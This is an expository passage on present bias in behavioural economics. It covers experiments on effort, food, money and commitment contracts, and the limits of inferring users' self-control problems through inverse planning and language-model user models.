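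Now a researcher asks her to predict how much work she will choose to do when tomorrow arrives. She correctly predicts that she will stop at w, because she does not discount the effort of work done immediately. A researcher who makes the usual assumption of a single β will conclude that she knows it is 0.75. She underestimates her bias, but the error shows only when she predicts how much work she will schedule tomorrow for the day after. She expects a limit of w/0.85 = 1.18w, but will choose 1.33w.

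The assumption can also distort the estimate of β. If work and pay both fall today, a single β would have no effect, and she should work as much as she does under her advance plans. But she stops at w, well short of those plans. A model with only one β can fit this choice only if its estimate of β moves towards 1. When Cerrone and colleagues imposed the assumption on their data, β and the participants' believed β came out closer together, which exaggerated the participants' self-knowledge.

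Without the assumption, the researchers estimated that β for effort was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the specification, and that participants believed it was 0.80 to 0.88. Participants chose about 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a future one, and predicted a difference of 10 percent. The average β for money ranged from 0.95 to 1.09 and did not differ significantly from 1, and about as many people favoured the future as the present. Roughly three-quarters of participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias for both effort and money.

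The result for money is less convincing than the one for effort. Participants earned only about 35 pence a day for the work they chose, too little to affect what most people would buy that evening. Those who chose in the morning also had to wait several hours for the payment, which may have hidden any present bias. The finding that people underestimate their bias over effort doesn't depend on those payments being tempting.

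### Food and drink

People also experience food and drink when they consume them, so these rewards share the main advantage of effort. Sprenger lists several experiments that found inconsistent choices, including some over drinks with delays of only a few minutes. In 1998 Read and van Leeuwen had people choose a snack a week in advance, then unexpectedly let them choose again on the day. The participants picked unhealthy snacks more often the second time. Sayman and Öncüler found similar reversals in a café that offered croissants as rewards.

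An assistant that orders someone's groceries could observe the same pattern if the user chooses fruit for the weekly order but chocolate on the evening itself. Sprenger thinks the evidence from direct consumption supports present bias, but he doubts that choices over a few minutes predict much about ordinary life. He also warns that some of the problems with money experiments may recur. For instance, a person might choose chocolate because she is hungrier than she expected to be. Present bias may also vary within a category such as food. Cerrone and colleagues cite work by Cheung and co-authors in which it differed between healthy and unhealthy foods, so an assistant that measured a user's β for salad might still misjudge her β for crisps.

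### Chores that people do too soon

People sometimes hurry to do unpleasant work, although present bias predicts that they will put it off. Freeman and Laughren gave 82 people at Simon Fraser University in Canada a batch of typing chores to finish on one day of their choice out of two or three. The number of chores depended on the day they chose. On each day, participants chose "today" or "not today" for many such schedules, and they earned 25 Canadian dollars if they met all the requirements.

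Participants choosing between two dates did the work at once 78 percent of the time, and 52 percent of the time even when waiting would have reduced the number of chores. Fifty of the 82 participants were time-consistent in every test, and 29 of those always finished on the first day if they could. The quasi-hyperbolic model fits this behaviour only with a β above 1.

Participants had to log in and do one chore every day whatever they chose, and they received daily reminders, so neither saving a login nor fear of forgetting explains why they finished early. Freeman and Laughren suggest that people may dislike delay itself or feel an urge to get started. Either motive can coexist with present bias. The Berkeley students had to work on both dates however they divided the tasks, so they had less chance to get the job out of the way. Freeman and Laughren's participants could get it over with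 in one day, as Casari and Dragone's students could with the noise.

A wish to be finished can therefore hide present bias. Suppose a user can file 20 receipts today or 16 equally tedious ones tomorrow, and she chooses today. If nothing but the tedium mattered, her β would have to be at least 20/16 = 1.25. But suppose the unfinished job would bother her tonight as much as filing 8 receipts. Then even with a β of 0.8, waiting would be as unpleasant as filing 0.8 × 16 + 8 = 20.8 receipts today, so she would still rather file the 20. An assistant that took her choice as proof of self-control might leave her without help on a long report that she can't finish in one sitting.

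Overestimating future free time can also make people's effort choices look more present-biased than they are. Someone who expects a quiet Thursday postpones work until then, and postpones it again when Thursday turns out to be busy. In an experiment, Gibson and co-authors rejected the hypothesis that present bias alone causes inconsistency over effort, and their results were consistent with this kind of optimism. They suggest that information about a person's own past choices could reduce procrastination. For example, an assistant with access to a user's calendar could show her how busy her last five Thursdays were.

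Laboratory methods can also understate present bias. In the Berkeley study, each choice made on the day had only a 9 percent chance of determining how much work the student did. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. A user deciding whether to start her tax return tonight faces certain discomfort, so she may be more tempted to put it off than experimental averages suggest.

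### Whether β for money predicts β for effort

Among the 75 Berkeley students with both estimates, Augenblick and colleagues found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between a person's β for money and her β for effort. This matters for an assistant linked to a bank account, which mostly has data on money, because its designers might hope to use the first as a guide to the second. The researchers also classed each student as present-biased or not in each domain. The correlation between those labels was 0.11, which was not significant. It implies that about 64 percent of the students who were present-biased over money were also present-biased over effort, compared with 52 percent of the rest.

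With data from both rounds of work, the correlation between the labels rose to 0.24 and became significant. Students classed as present-biased over money also tended to have a lower β for effort, although the two β estimates remained almost uncorrelated. There may therefore be a weak relationship, but it would be of little use for judging an individual.

Measurement error could conceal a stronger correlation between the money and effort measures. The estimates for money clustered so closely around 1 that they left little variation to correlate with anything. The effort measure was unstable. Students who cut their planned work when the day came in a first-round choice did so again in the matching second-round choice about 35 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for other students. The size of a student's revisions in one round did not correlate significantly with their size in the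 next. Careless answers probably contributed. *External and internal consistency of choices made in convex time budgets* reports that many choices in the published version of the Berkeley data moved the wrong way when the exchange rate changed, especially in a replication that Augenblick and colleagues ran.

Choices over money can still help predict how people handle money. Sprenger notes that estimates based on these choices sometimes correspond closely to real behaviour, despite their flaws, and his work with Meier relates them to credit-card borrowing. The assistant might therefore learn something about the courier's risk of running up debt from her Friday payouts. To learn whether she puts off her tax return, it would need to ask when she plans to do it and then check whether she does it that day.

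## How AI systems infer present bias from behaviour

An assistant usually has a record of what its user did but not of what she had planned. To infer a self-control problem from that record, it needs a theory of how preferences lead to actions. In inverse planning, the designer expresses this theory as a model that predicts choices from a person's preferences, biases and carelessness. The assistant then works backwards from the observed choices to the combination of preferences, biases and carelessness that most probably produced them. Machine-learning researchers call closely related methods inverse reinforcement learning.

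### Working backwards from a choice

An early version that allows for present bias comes from Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their model assumes that people tend to choose what they value most but sometimes slip:

chance of choosing an option ∝ exp(α × value of the option)

When α = 0, the person chooses at random. When α is large, she picks the best option almost every time. A low α therefore means a lot of noise, or error that the model does not explain.

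Consider the user from the exercise example on the morning itself. Exercising is worth −1 to her if β = 0.7 and 2 if β = 1, while staying at home is worth 0 either way. With α = 1, she stays at home with probability 0.73 if she is present-biased and 0.12 if she isn't. Suppose the assistant begins by thinking the two equally likely and then sees her stay in bed once. The probability that she is present-biased becomes

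0.73 / (0.73 + 0.12) = 0.86

If the designer had set α at 0.2, the two chances would have been 0.55 and 0.40, and the answer would have been 0.58. Depending on the designer's assumption about noise, the same morning in bed can be strong evidence of present bias or hardly any.

This calculation also assumes that the assistant knows how much she gains from exercise. Suppose an unbiased user gains 7 units of well-being from it instead of 10. Exercising is worth −8 + 7 = −1 to her too, so she stays in bed as often as the present-biased user, and the assistant can't tell the two apart however many mornings it observes. It could tell them apart by their plans, because the night before, the present-biased user values exercising at 1.4 and the unbiased user values it at −1.

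### The donut shop and the café

Evans and colleagues found evidence of people's plans in the routes they take. In their simulated town, a walker chooses between restaurants that each have an immediate reward and a delayed one, so a donut shop can be tempting on arrival even if a vegetarian café is better overall. The walker gives a reward d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how strongly she discounts. Under this hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, which produces the same kind of abandoned plan as a β below 1.

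The naive and sophisticated versions differ in how the walker predicts her own later choices. A naive walker measures delays from today, so she expects to weigh donuts against vegetables tomorrow as she does now. A sophisticated walker measures them from the moment of each future choice, so she foresees the temptation. In the paper's examples, a naive walker called Alice sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth, a sophisticated walker, takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

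To work backwards, the program considers many possible walkers, who differ in their preferences, beliefs about which places are open, k, α, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. It multiplies each walker's prior probability by the probability that such a walker would take the observed route. Alice's walk could mean that she is very noisy. If she is naive instead, she must value the café more than the donuts, because she set out for it, but only somewhat more, because she stopped for donuts on the way.

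In another example, a woman walks to lunch three times. She ends up with donuts twice and once takes a longer route to the café. Counting her choices suggests that she prefers donuts. A version of the model without time inconsistency gives the same result, as do systems that treat engagement as preference. But the full model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. The detour makes sense for someone who wants the café and doesn't trust herself near donuts, whereas someone who preferred donuts would have taken it only by mistake.

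The figure depends on how likely the designer thinks such mistakes are. Evans and colleagues report that it rises above 0.59 as the prior probability of high noise falls. The table uses invented numbers to show why. Each entry is the chance that a person of that kind would make these three trips.

| | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the café but is tempted by donuts | 0.10 | 0.03 |
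| Prefers donuts | 0.01 | 0.06 |

If the two preferences are equally likely beforehand and h is the prior probability of high noise, then

P(prefers café) = (0.10 (1 − h) + 0.03 h) / (0.11 (1 − h) + 0.09 h)

With h = 0.6 this gives 0.59, matching the paper's figure. Lowering h to 0.3 raises it to 0.76, because noise is needed to explain a donut lover's detour. Raising h to 0.8 lowers it to 0.47, so the same three lunches now favour donuts. An assistant could therefore encourage a user towards the café or the donut shop depending on the value of h, which its designer chose before seeing her.

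Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54 percent thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of 7 points, so the group may have been evenly divided. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and saw her choose the café on earlier trips. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's and Beth's routes. A different group, who did not know what the walker knew and had seen no earlier trips, suggested temptation less often than they said that she didn't realise a shop was closed or liked one donut shop better than the other. The model also ranked those explanations above temptation.

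Onlookers thus readily inferred a self-control problem only after the researchers had ruled out ignorance and shown them what the walker usually preferred. An assistant reading bank transactions often has neither kind of information. Agreement with onlookers is also a weak test, since onlookers can be wrong about other people's motives. Evans and colleagues list a better standard among their priorities.

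### What unlimited data cannot settle

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that for people who don't discount exponentially, even unlimited data on behaviour wouldn't remove the dependence on the designer's assumptions.

They illustrate the difficulty of defining good choices for such a person with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 unit. The member can then exercise, which costs 16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, which are worth 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights on successive steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

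−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it. A sophisticated person foresees this and goes home without buying. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who buys and exercises because she sticks to her original plan.

An assistant that sees a user buy a membership and go home may still be wrong about what she wants, even if it knows that she is naive and discounts in exactly this way. A second naive user might get 1 unit of pleasure from owning a membership, lose 1 unit by exercising and gain nothing from the exercise afterwards. Like the first user, she values buying at 1 beforehand, since she expects to go home afterwards, and values exercising at −1 once she is at the gym. Both users compare the same numbers at both decisions, so they behave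 identically at every level of noise.

They need opposite advice, though. If the assistant ignores discounting and adds up the units, the first user gains 13 by buying and exercising. The second gains 1 by buying and going home, and exercising would eliminate that gain. Sending both to the gym would help the first and harm the second. The assistant can't tell them apart because it observes only two comparisons but has three unknown quantities to recover.

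The same gap is harmless for an exponential discounter if the assistant plans with her discount factor. The assistant doesn't need to know all her preferences, because the option she chooses most often at each step is also the best one for her.

Skalse and Abate's general result is that, for any preferences a person might have, other preferences exist that would produce exactly the same behaviour but have a different best policy under exponential discounting. It requires several assumptions:

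- The person faces a finite number of situations and options, and the process always ends within a fixed number of steps. Hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless future, so without this condition the value of a plan might be infinite.
- She chooses by the noisy rule above, applied to naive, sophisticated or resolute valuations.
- Her choices affect the chance of reaching at least one later situation before the process ends.
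- Her discounting between now and the next step differs from the discounting that the assistant uses to plan for her.

In the quasi-hyperbolic model, the person's discount factor for the first step is βδ, so the last condition holds for every present-biased user (β below 1) whom an assistant tries to help by setting β to 1 and planning with δ alone. A companion theorem requires only that the two ways of discounting differ at some point within the time available, but it guarantees the problem in some environments, not all.

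The result is about what behaviour in one environment can prove. It doesn't show that the rival preferences are plausible, and most people who buy a gym membership probably hope to get something from exercise. More varied evidence can also help. If the assistant offered each user a binding appointment to exercise tomorrow, the first user would value it at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and accept, while the second would value it at −1/2 and decline. The assistant could also ask the users what they hope to gain.

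*Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making* (Cao, Wu and Xu, 2024) studies robo-advisers, which manage investments automatically. It gives conditions under which an observer can recover both a client's utility and her discounting from her saving and investment decisions alone. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the paper's formula attaches each discount weight to a calendar date, such as the year a child starts college, rather than to the distance from the present. A client described by this formula can care a great deal about one year, but she never abandons a plan when the day comes. The paper's learning algorithm is more restrictive still, because it assumes exponential discounting. A robo-adviser using it could estimate how patient a client is, but would miss every case of present bias because it has no way to represent it.

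### When the right explanation is missing

The calculations so far included the true explanation among the possibilities. Suppose the assistant considers three reasons why the courier might take her $95 early. Before looking at her payouts, it gives a probability of 0.3 to present bias, 0.3 to a shortage of cash and 0.4 to neither. It expects a present-biased courier to cash out early on 80 percent of Fridays, one who is short of cash on 70 percent, and anyone else on 20 percent. It then sees one early payout:

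P(present-biased) = 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.53 = 0.45

If the designer never thought of cash shortages, the middle term disappears and the answer is 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.75, even though nothing about the courier has changed. The assistant has divided the missing explanation's probability between the two that remain, and present bias received most of it because it predicts early payouts better than the other does.

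The following Monday, the assistant asks which payment she will want on Friday, and on Friday she takes the one she named. A present-biased courier would keep to her plan with probability 0.4, since she often intends to wait and then gives in. The other two would do so with probability 0.85. A courier who knows she is short of cash can predict that she will cash out, and the remaining 15 percent allows for surprises. The table shows how the probabilities change.

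| Explanation | Before | After one early payout | After the kept plan | After one early payout, shortage omitted | After the kept plan, shortage omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Short of cash | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.52 | – | – |
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

When all three explanations are considered, a shortage of cash is now the most likely, but an assistant whose model omits it still rates present bias as more likely than not.

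Observing more Fridays would make the second assistant's inference worse. The courier cashed out on eight of ten Fridays. If the Fridays are independent given the explanation, and the assistant hasn't asked about her plans, the full model gives present bias a probability of 0.56, while the model that omits cash shortages gives it more than 0.999. A high confidence threshold guards against too little data but not against a missing explanation, so an assistant using the model that omits cash shortages would intervene at a 99 percent threshold even if the courier were only short of money.

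Even with the full model, the assistant learns slowly from payouts, because the model predicts almost the same behaviour for present-biased and cash-short couriers. If the courier is short of cash, the assistant would need about two years of Friday payouts, on average, before they favoured that explanation by 20 to 1. One kept plan shifts the odds as much as about six months of Friday payouts. These probabilities are invented, but the reason for the difference is general. People with different motives often do the same thing, and differ more in whether they foresaw doing it.

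### Wrong options and wrong models of behaviour

A model is misspecified when it leaves out or misdescribes something that matters. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate argue that misspecification is unavoidable in practice, since avoiding it would require a full account of how preferences produce behaviour, which would answer many of the main questions of psychology. The important question is then whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the conclusions, and they review several attempts to answer it.

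Freedman and co-authors studied what happens when the observer is wrong about which options the person had, and found that the consequences could in some cases be catastrophic. Suppose that on six of the ten Fridays, a fault in the employer's app had removed the courier's option to wait. She would then have chosen the early payment on only two of the four Fridays when she had a choice. Her bank record would be the same whether the early payments were forced or chosen, so an assistant that assumed both options were always open would count the six forced payouts as lapses of self-control.

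Chan and co-authors tested models of behaviour taken from psychology. According to Skalse and Abate, the tests confirmed that using the wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred preferences, and that the errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. This is a reason to include present bias in the model, as Evans and colleagues did, and equally a reason to include shortage of cash and doubt about payment, which lowered the courier's apparent β in the same way.

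Designers might prefer to let the system learn people's biases from data. Shah and co-authors tried learning biases and preferences in two separate steps, and met serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a system that learns both at once from a single stream of behaviour and favours the simplest overall account. They proved that some accounts will always fit the data without solving the problem. For instance, such a system could conclude that the courier has no biases and just wants to be paid early. That account is simple and fits what she does every Friday, but the system would miss a real self-control problem.

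### Language models that infer motives

Systems built since 2025 mostly skip the formal model. Their designers use a language model to describe the user and explain her behaviour from screenshots or emails. This allows a much wider range of explanations, because the output can include ones nobody listed in advance, such as an unpaid bill or a sick child. But nobody can inspect the language model's priors or see which explanations it did not evaluate.

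*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a general user model, or GUM, that turns such data into short statements about the user, each with a confidence score from 1 to 10. As new observations arrive, the system retrieves related statements and revises them. In one example, it records that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and later that she sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, each with a confidence of 6. It then combines these into a new statement, that she is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

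The first author, whose recipes these were, confirms that they are a favourite distraction. But the system inferred a habit, and something close to a self-control problem, from only two glimpses of recipes, and it gave that inference the highest possible confidence. The same two observations would also fit someone who takes planned breaks and has a colleague who likes to cook. Because the language model sets the confidence score itself, a reader can't look for the missing explanation in a calculation, as they could with the courier.

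Shaikh and colleagues tested the system on 18 people, each of whom supplied 200 emails and judged a sample of the resulting statements. Participants judged 76 percent of the full system's statements correct, including every statement with a confidence score of 10. Most of the error in the confidence scores came from scores that were too low, so the scores could help an assistant decide when to hold back. But the published examples include claims that are much easier to confirm than one about willpower, such as that a user is annoyed by notifications from a website, and the researchers give no separate accuracy figure for statements about self-control. Some errors also came from data unrelated to the user's choices, as when the system treated a phishing email as a sign of one participant's interests.

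*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for motives directly. Its system collects observations from each day's screen activity, has a language model group those that conflict or recur, and writes an "insight" about each group. It then repeats the process across days. In several cases, the system diagnosed procrastination. It concluded that one participant avoided decisions about her own career while acting decisively for others, and that another used constant preparation to put off difficult work.

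In a test with nine people and 174 ratings, participants rated these insights much higher for depth than GUM's statements, with an average of 1.17 against −0.37 on a scale from −3 to 3. For accuracy, the insights averaged 1.30 and GUM's statements 1.72, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Statements that went further into motives may therefore have been less accurate, though the sample is too small to be sure.

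The mistakes that Zhao and colleagues report resemble the artifacts in economic experiments. The system had observed one student only during spring break, and she said its conclusions described her that week, not in general. An economist who measured the courier's patience in the week before payday would make the same error. For another participant, the system treated the conflict between cooking with friends and doing research as a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that anything was wrong. He may have wanted to cook, in which case the system had mistaken a preference for a lapse in self-control.

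Zhao and colleagues also built an assistant, Dawn, that acts on these insights. For one user who was writing a report, Dawn drew on an insight that she switched between apps and browsed social media to cope with difficult tasks. It proposed dividing the report into small tasks with scheduled breaks to prevent unproductive switching. An assistant without the insight proposed an outline. Twelve participants rated 140 such proposals. They rated Dawn's as better at addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and as equally useful immediately. The study did not measure whether the proposals helped people with a self-control problem get more done, or caused people without one to get less done.

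### Users' ratings as a test of self-control

A third system, Tempo, builds a list of a person's long-term goals from a week of computer use and then lets her correct it. In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, its designers, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), acknowledge that the same action can serve many different goals and that more data or better models can't always show which. Before it starts, Tempo asks the user about her roles, daily demands and sources of stress. Her answers might reveal a shortage of money or time that screenshots would miss.

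Fourteen participants rated 80 percent of the goals as accurate. Sapkota and colleagues defined accuracy as being factually grounded in what the person had done, so the figure doesn't measure how well the system read motives. Two simpler versions of the system, one without the questionnaire and one that also lacked the step-by-step analysis, each scored 79 percent. When participants judged whether the whole list reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do, Tempo averaged only 0.57 on a scale from −3 to 3. The questionnaire improved how well individual goals matched people's priorities, but it also caused errors, such as one that led a participant to point out that they were not about to become a software engineer.

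Being watched also changed what people did. One participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions, and a third blocked WhatsApp. If any of them normally had trouble staying on task, Tempo's data from that week would not have shown it. Some participants stopped noticing the system after a few days, so the effect may fade, but an assistant that starts giving advice in its first week could easily miss a real problem.

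The three teams checked inferred self-control problems only against the user's opinion. That is a reasonable standard for many facts about a person, but people often fail to see their own present bias, as the participants in Fedyk's experiment did. If an assistant had told those participants that they tended to put off unpleasant work, many would presumably have marked the statement as wrong even though it was correct.

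Users can also accept a false diagnosis. Sapkota and colleagues found that several participants approved goals without looking at the evidence because the system had said something flattering or validating. They compare this to the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept vague personality descriptions as uniquely one's own. A statement such as "you put off difficult tasks when you feel under pressure" is true of nearly everyone at some time, so a user's agreement with it is little evidence of whether her β is 0.7 or 1.

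In a better test, researchers would record a user's plan in advance, have the system predict whether she will keep to it, and then observe what she does. They would also have to ask what had changed when she broke a plan, because a sore knee or an unexpected bill would otherwise count as a correct prediction of present bias. The three studies used either four days to about a week of screen data or a batch of old emails, and none collected plans in this way. Their results show that language models can produce accounts of motive that people recognise, but the rates of false alarms and misses remain unknown.

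## Commitment: whom it helps and whom it harms

An assistant that has correctly diagnosed present bias could help its user by holding her to her plans. Whether a commitment is worth the flexibility she gives up depends on how often she has a good reason to change her mind and whether she can tell in advance how strong a commitment she needs.

### Normal weeks and bad weeks

Suppose a user can go to a weekly exercise class, and each class brings a later benefit of 10. The burden of going is 7 in a normal week and 20 in a bad one, when she or her child is ill, which happens one week in ten. If she is unbiased, she goes in normal weeks, gaining 3 each time, and stays home in bad ones, so she gains an average of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 per week. If an assistant forced her to go every week, she would also lose 10 in each bad week, and her average gain would fall to 2.7 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7.

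A user with β = 0.55 values the later benefit at only 5.5 when the day comes. That is less than 7, so she never goes and her average week is worth 0. Forcing her to go raises that average to 1.7, on the long-run view that sets β to 1. The same rule leaves the first user 1 unit a week worse off.

If two weeks in ten are bad, forced attendance is worth 0.4 a week to each user. The unbiased user would otherwise have had 2.4, so she loses 2.0, while the present-biased user gains 0.4. Once more than about 23 percent of weeks are bad, forced attendance harms both. An assistant therefore needs to estimate how often a user has bad weeks as well as her β. The more common bad weeks are, the stronger its evidence of present bias must be before it forces attendance.

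A fine is more flexible than force. On a normal day, going to the class feels to the present-biased user like −7 + 5.5 = −1.5, so an immediate fine of slightly more than 1.5 for staying at home is enough to make her go. In a bad week, going feels like −14.5, so she stays at home and pays the fine. The table gives the value of an average week under each arrangement.

| User | Bad weeks | Free choice | Forced attendance | Fine of 1.5 |
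|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 10% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2.55 |
| β = 0.55 | 10% | 0 | 1.7 | 2.55 |
| Unbiased | 20% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| β = 0.55 | 20% | 0 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The fine gives the present-biased user most of what she could gain and costs the unbiased user little, but only if someone sets it correctly. A fine of 1.4 would leave the present-biased user at home every week, 1.4 poorer each time. If the fine arrived later, she would discount it along with the benefit, and it would have to exceed 1.5/0.55, or about 2.7.

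### Gym members who committed to going more and going less

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested whether people choose commitments that suit them, using 1,248 members of a gym in a large Midwestern American city. Members chose between $80 outright and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Most also faced this choice with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. The conditional payment is never larger than the outright one, so a member has a reason to prefer it only if she wants to push her future self to go.

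Many members did prefer the contract: 64 percent at 8 visits, 49 percent at 12 and 32 percent at 16. The researchers gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random, and it raised attendance by 3.51 visits among those who had wanted it and by 4.04 among those who hadn't. Economists have often taken demand for such contracts, and their effect on behaviour, as proof that people know about their present bias and benefit from commitment, but here the members who wanted the contract responded less than those who didn't.

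The researchers then offered the opposite contracts, such as one that paid $80 only if the member went 11 times or fewer. Between 27 and 34 percent of members chose these. Of those who committed to going more, nearly half also committed to going less at the same threshold. A person might choose either contract to address a self-control problem, but choosing both can't solve one.

Misreading doesn't explain the overlap. Members who expected to make many visits thought they were likely to meet the terms of the "more" contracts and unlikely to meet those of the "fewer" contracts, so they could tell the two apart. Only 3.5 percent failed an attention check. Members who expected to exceed the limit by two or four visits chose the "fewer" contracts almost as often as everyone else, so those contracts didn't appeal only to people who rarely went anyway.

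Carrera and colleagues suggest that people make errors when they value unfamiliar contracts, or like saying yes to offers. Some may assume that an institution wouldn't offer something worthless. Even unbiased errors inflate demand when few people want the product. If 5 percent of people want a commitment and 10 percent of all choices are mistakes, then 14 percent will choose it (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and about two-thirds of them won't want it. An assistant that proposes pledges in a friendly and confident tone could easily get the same kind of agreement.

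### Measuring self-knowledge without commitments

To find out who actually had a self-control problem, the researchers separately asked members to forecast how often they would go to the gym if paid various amounts per visit, from nothing to $12, and to state the largest fixed sum they would give up for each payment scheme. An unbiased member who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she would give up $10, the additional $2 shows that she wants the payment partly because it will get her to the gym. On average, members valued the change in their own behaviour at $1.78 per extra visit, so they were somewhat aware of a problem.

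They also underestimated it. Without any payment, they forecast 11.5 visits in four weeks and made 7.2. The researchers combined these measurements in a model in which the effort of going varies from day to day:

average visits in 28 days = 28 × (1 − exp(−λ β (b + p)))

Here b is the later benefit of a visit, p is the payment for it, and a larger λ means that low-effort days are more common. Members' forecasts follow the same formula, but use the β they believe they have. The gap between forecast and actual visits shows how far the believed β is above the true β, and the amount of money members would give up to influence their own behavior shows how far the believed β is below 1. The estimates were 0.55 for the true β, 0.84 for the believed β and $9.66 for the benefit of a visit. The average internality was $4.39 per visit.

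If the user in the weekly exercise class believed their β was 0.84, they would expect to go without help and see no use for a fine. Uncertainty should reduce demand for commitment further, as it did for Laibson's procrastinator, who preferred to leave the date of his chore open. Carrera and colleagues extend his argument. In one of their examples, the effort of going is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the benefit at least 20 percent of the time. Under these conditions, nobody who believes their β is 0.8 or higher should want any commitment. By this reasoning, much of the demand at the gym must have come from something other than self-knowledge.

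Another part of the experiment supports that reading. Before asking any questions, the researchers showed half the members a graph of their visits over the previous 20 weeks. In the first wave, the graph alone had no effect. In later waves, members also had to estimate their weekly average from the graph, and they learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This lowered the average believed β from 0.86 to 0.78 and reduced demand for commitments to visit more often, apparently because members had become less confident of reaching the target. To improve a user's self-knowledge, an assistant may therefore need to do more than show her record. If it succeeds, she may sensibly refuse the next pledge it offers.

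Across members, choosing a commitment was almost unrelated to true or believed β. Those who overestimated their attendance most were more likely to choose one. In the Berkeley effort study, demand for commitment was weakly but positively correlated with present bias. Other studies reviewed by Carrera and colleagues differ on the direction of the link, so an assistant has little basis for diagnosing present bias from a user's "yes, hold me to it."

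### What the contracts cost

On the long-run view, the model implies that people who took up the contracts lost an average of $7.91 at 8 visits, $18.69 at 12 and $10.51 at 16. A rough calculation helps explain the loss at 12 visits. The contract added 2.47 visits per person who took it up. At $9.66 per visit, the later benefit was about $24, before subtracting the effort of going. But 35 percent of those who took up the contract missed the target and gave up $80, an average loss of $28 per person.

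Someone else receives the money that members forfeit, though. If only health benefits and effort count, the contracts produced a small gain for society. The researchers calculate that a simple payment would produce a larger one. Paying every member $1.90 per visit would raise average attendance as much as offering the 12-visit contract did, and would produce a net gain of $4.39 per person. The best payment in their model, $7.54 per visit, would produce a net gain of $9.36 per person.

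One reason is that the payment reaches everybody, while the contract changes the behaviour only of those who accept it. They need help no more than the others do, and the contract pushes them into visits on increasingly inconvenient days. It also gives someone who needs 12 visits in four weeks little reason to hurry at first and a strong reason near the end, and the attendance records show this late rush. A payment per visit gives the same encouragement every day. The maker of an assistant may have no money for such payments, but an employer or health insurer that supplies the assistant might.

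These welfare figures are model estimates that rest on the disputed long-run view, and nobody observed the members' well-being directly. The model accurately predicted the 12-visit contract's effect on average attendance, but it matched the share of members who reached the target only when it allowed for both frequent and infrequent gym-goers.

Carrera and colleagues note several limits to their results. They studied one type of contract at one university-affiliated gym. The $80 at stake was the researchers' money, and people might think harder about a larger stake. The experiment also didn't vary how uncertain members were about future effort, which matters a great deal in the theory. Any two noisy measures of present bias will correlate weakly, so a person's wish to commit may still contain some information about her present bias. The results do show that a commitment's popularity and its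 effect on behaviour, the two things an app developer can measure most easily, don't prove that it helps.

### Fines that are too small

If the user whose β is 0.55 believes it is 0.65, she expects to value the benefit of exercise at 6.5 on the day, which is 0.5 short of the cost. She therefore signs up for a fine of slightly more than 0.5, when she needs one of 1.5. Each week she stays at home and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than she was without the commitment. If she instead believed her β was 0.56, which is closer to the truth, she would choose a fine of about 1.4 and lose that much every week. A slightly naive person can lose more than a very naive one, who sees no need to sign up.

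John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, proves a general version of this result for someone saving towards a purchase. A fully sophisticated saver picks the smallest penalty that will work, but a partially naive one always underestimates the penalty she needs, so she defaults. Sophisticated people with severe present bias may decline to commit, because the penalty they need would cost too much if they lost their income and couldn't pay in.

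To test this, John ran an experiment with 913 people in low-income areas of the southern Philippines, almost all of them women who managed their household's budget. Bank marketers helped them plan their saving for a coming expense, such as school fees, over three to six months. Half were then offered an account that committed them to fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. If they fell three deposits behind, they would pay a penalty to a charity. They chose the amount themselves, subject to a minimum of either 150 pesos, about a day's wage, or 250 pesos.

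Of those who heard the offer, 27 percent opened an account. By their target dates, people in the group that received the offer had saved an average of 429 pesos more at the bank than people in a comparison group, who had saved 27 pesos. A designer who looked only at average savings would have missed that 63 of the 114 clients, or 55 percent, defaulted and paid a penalty. Of these, 35 never made a deposit after the first, and 31 lost everything in the account to the penalty. The other 51 clients completed their plans.

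Bad luck can't explain why about 31 percent of clients stopped immediately after opening the account, since a survey found that households had emergencies at a rate of only about 3 percent a week. Four-fifths of clients chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed, which fits the theory that they underestimated how large a penalty they needed.

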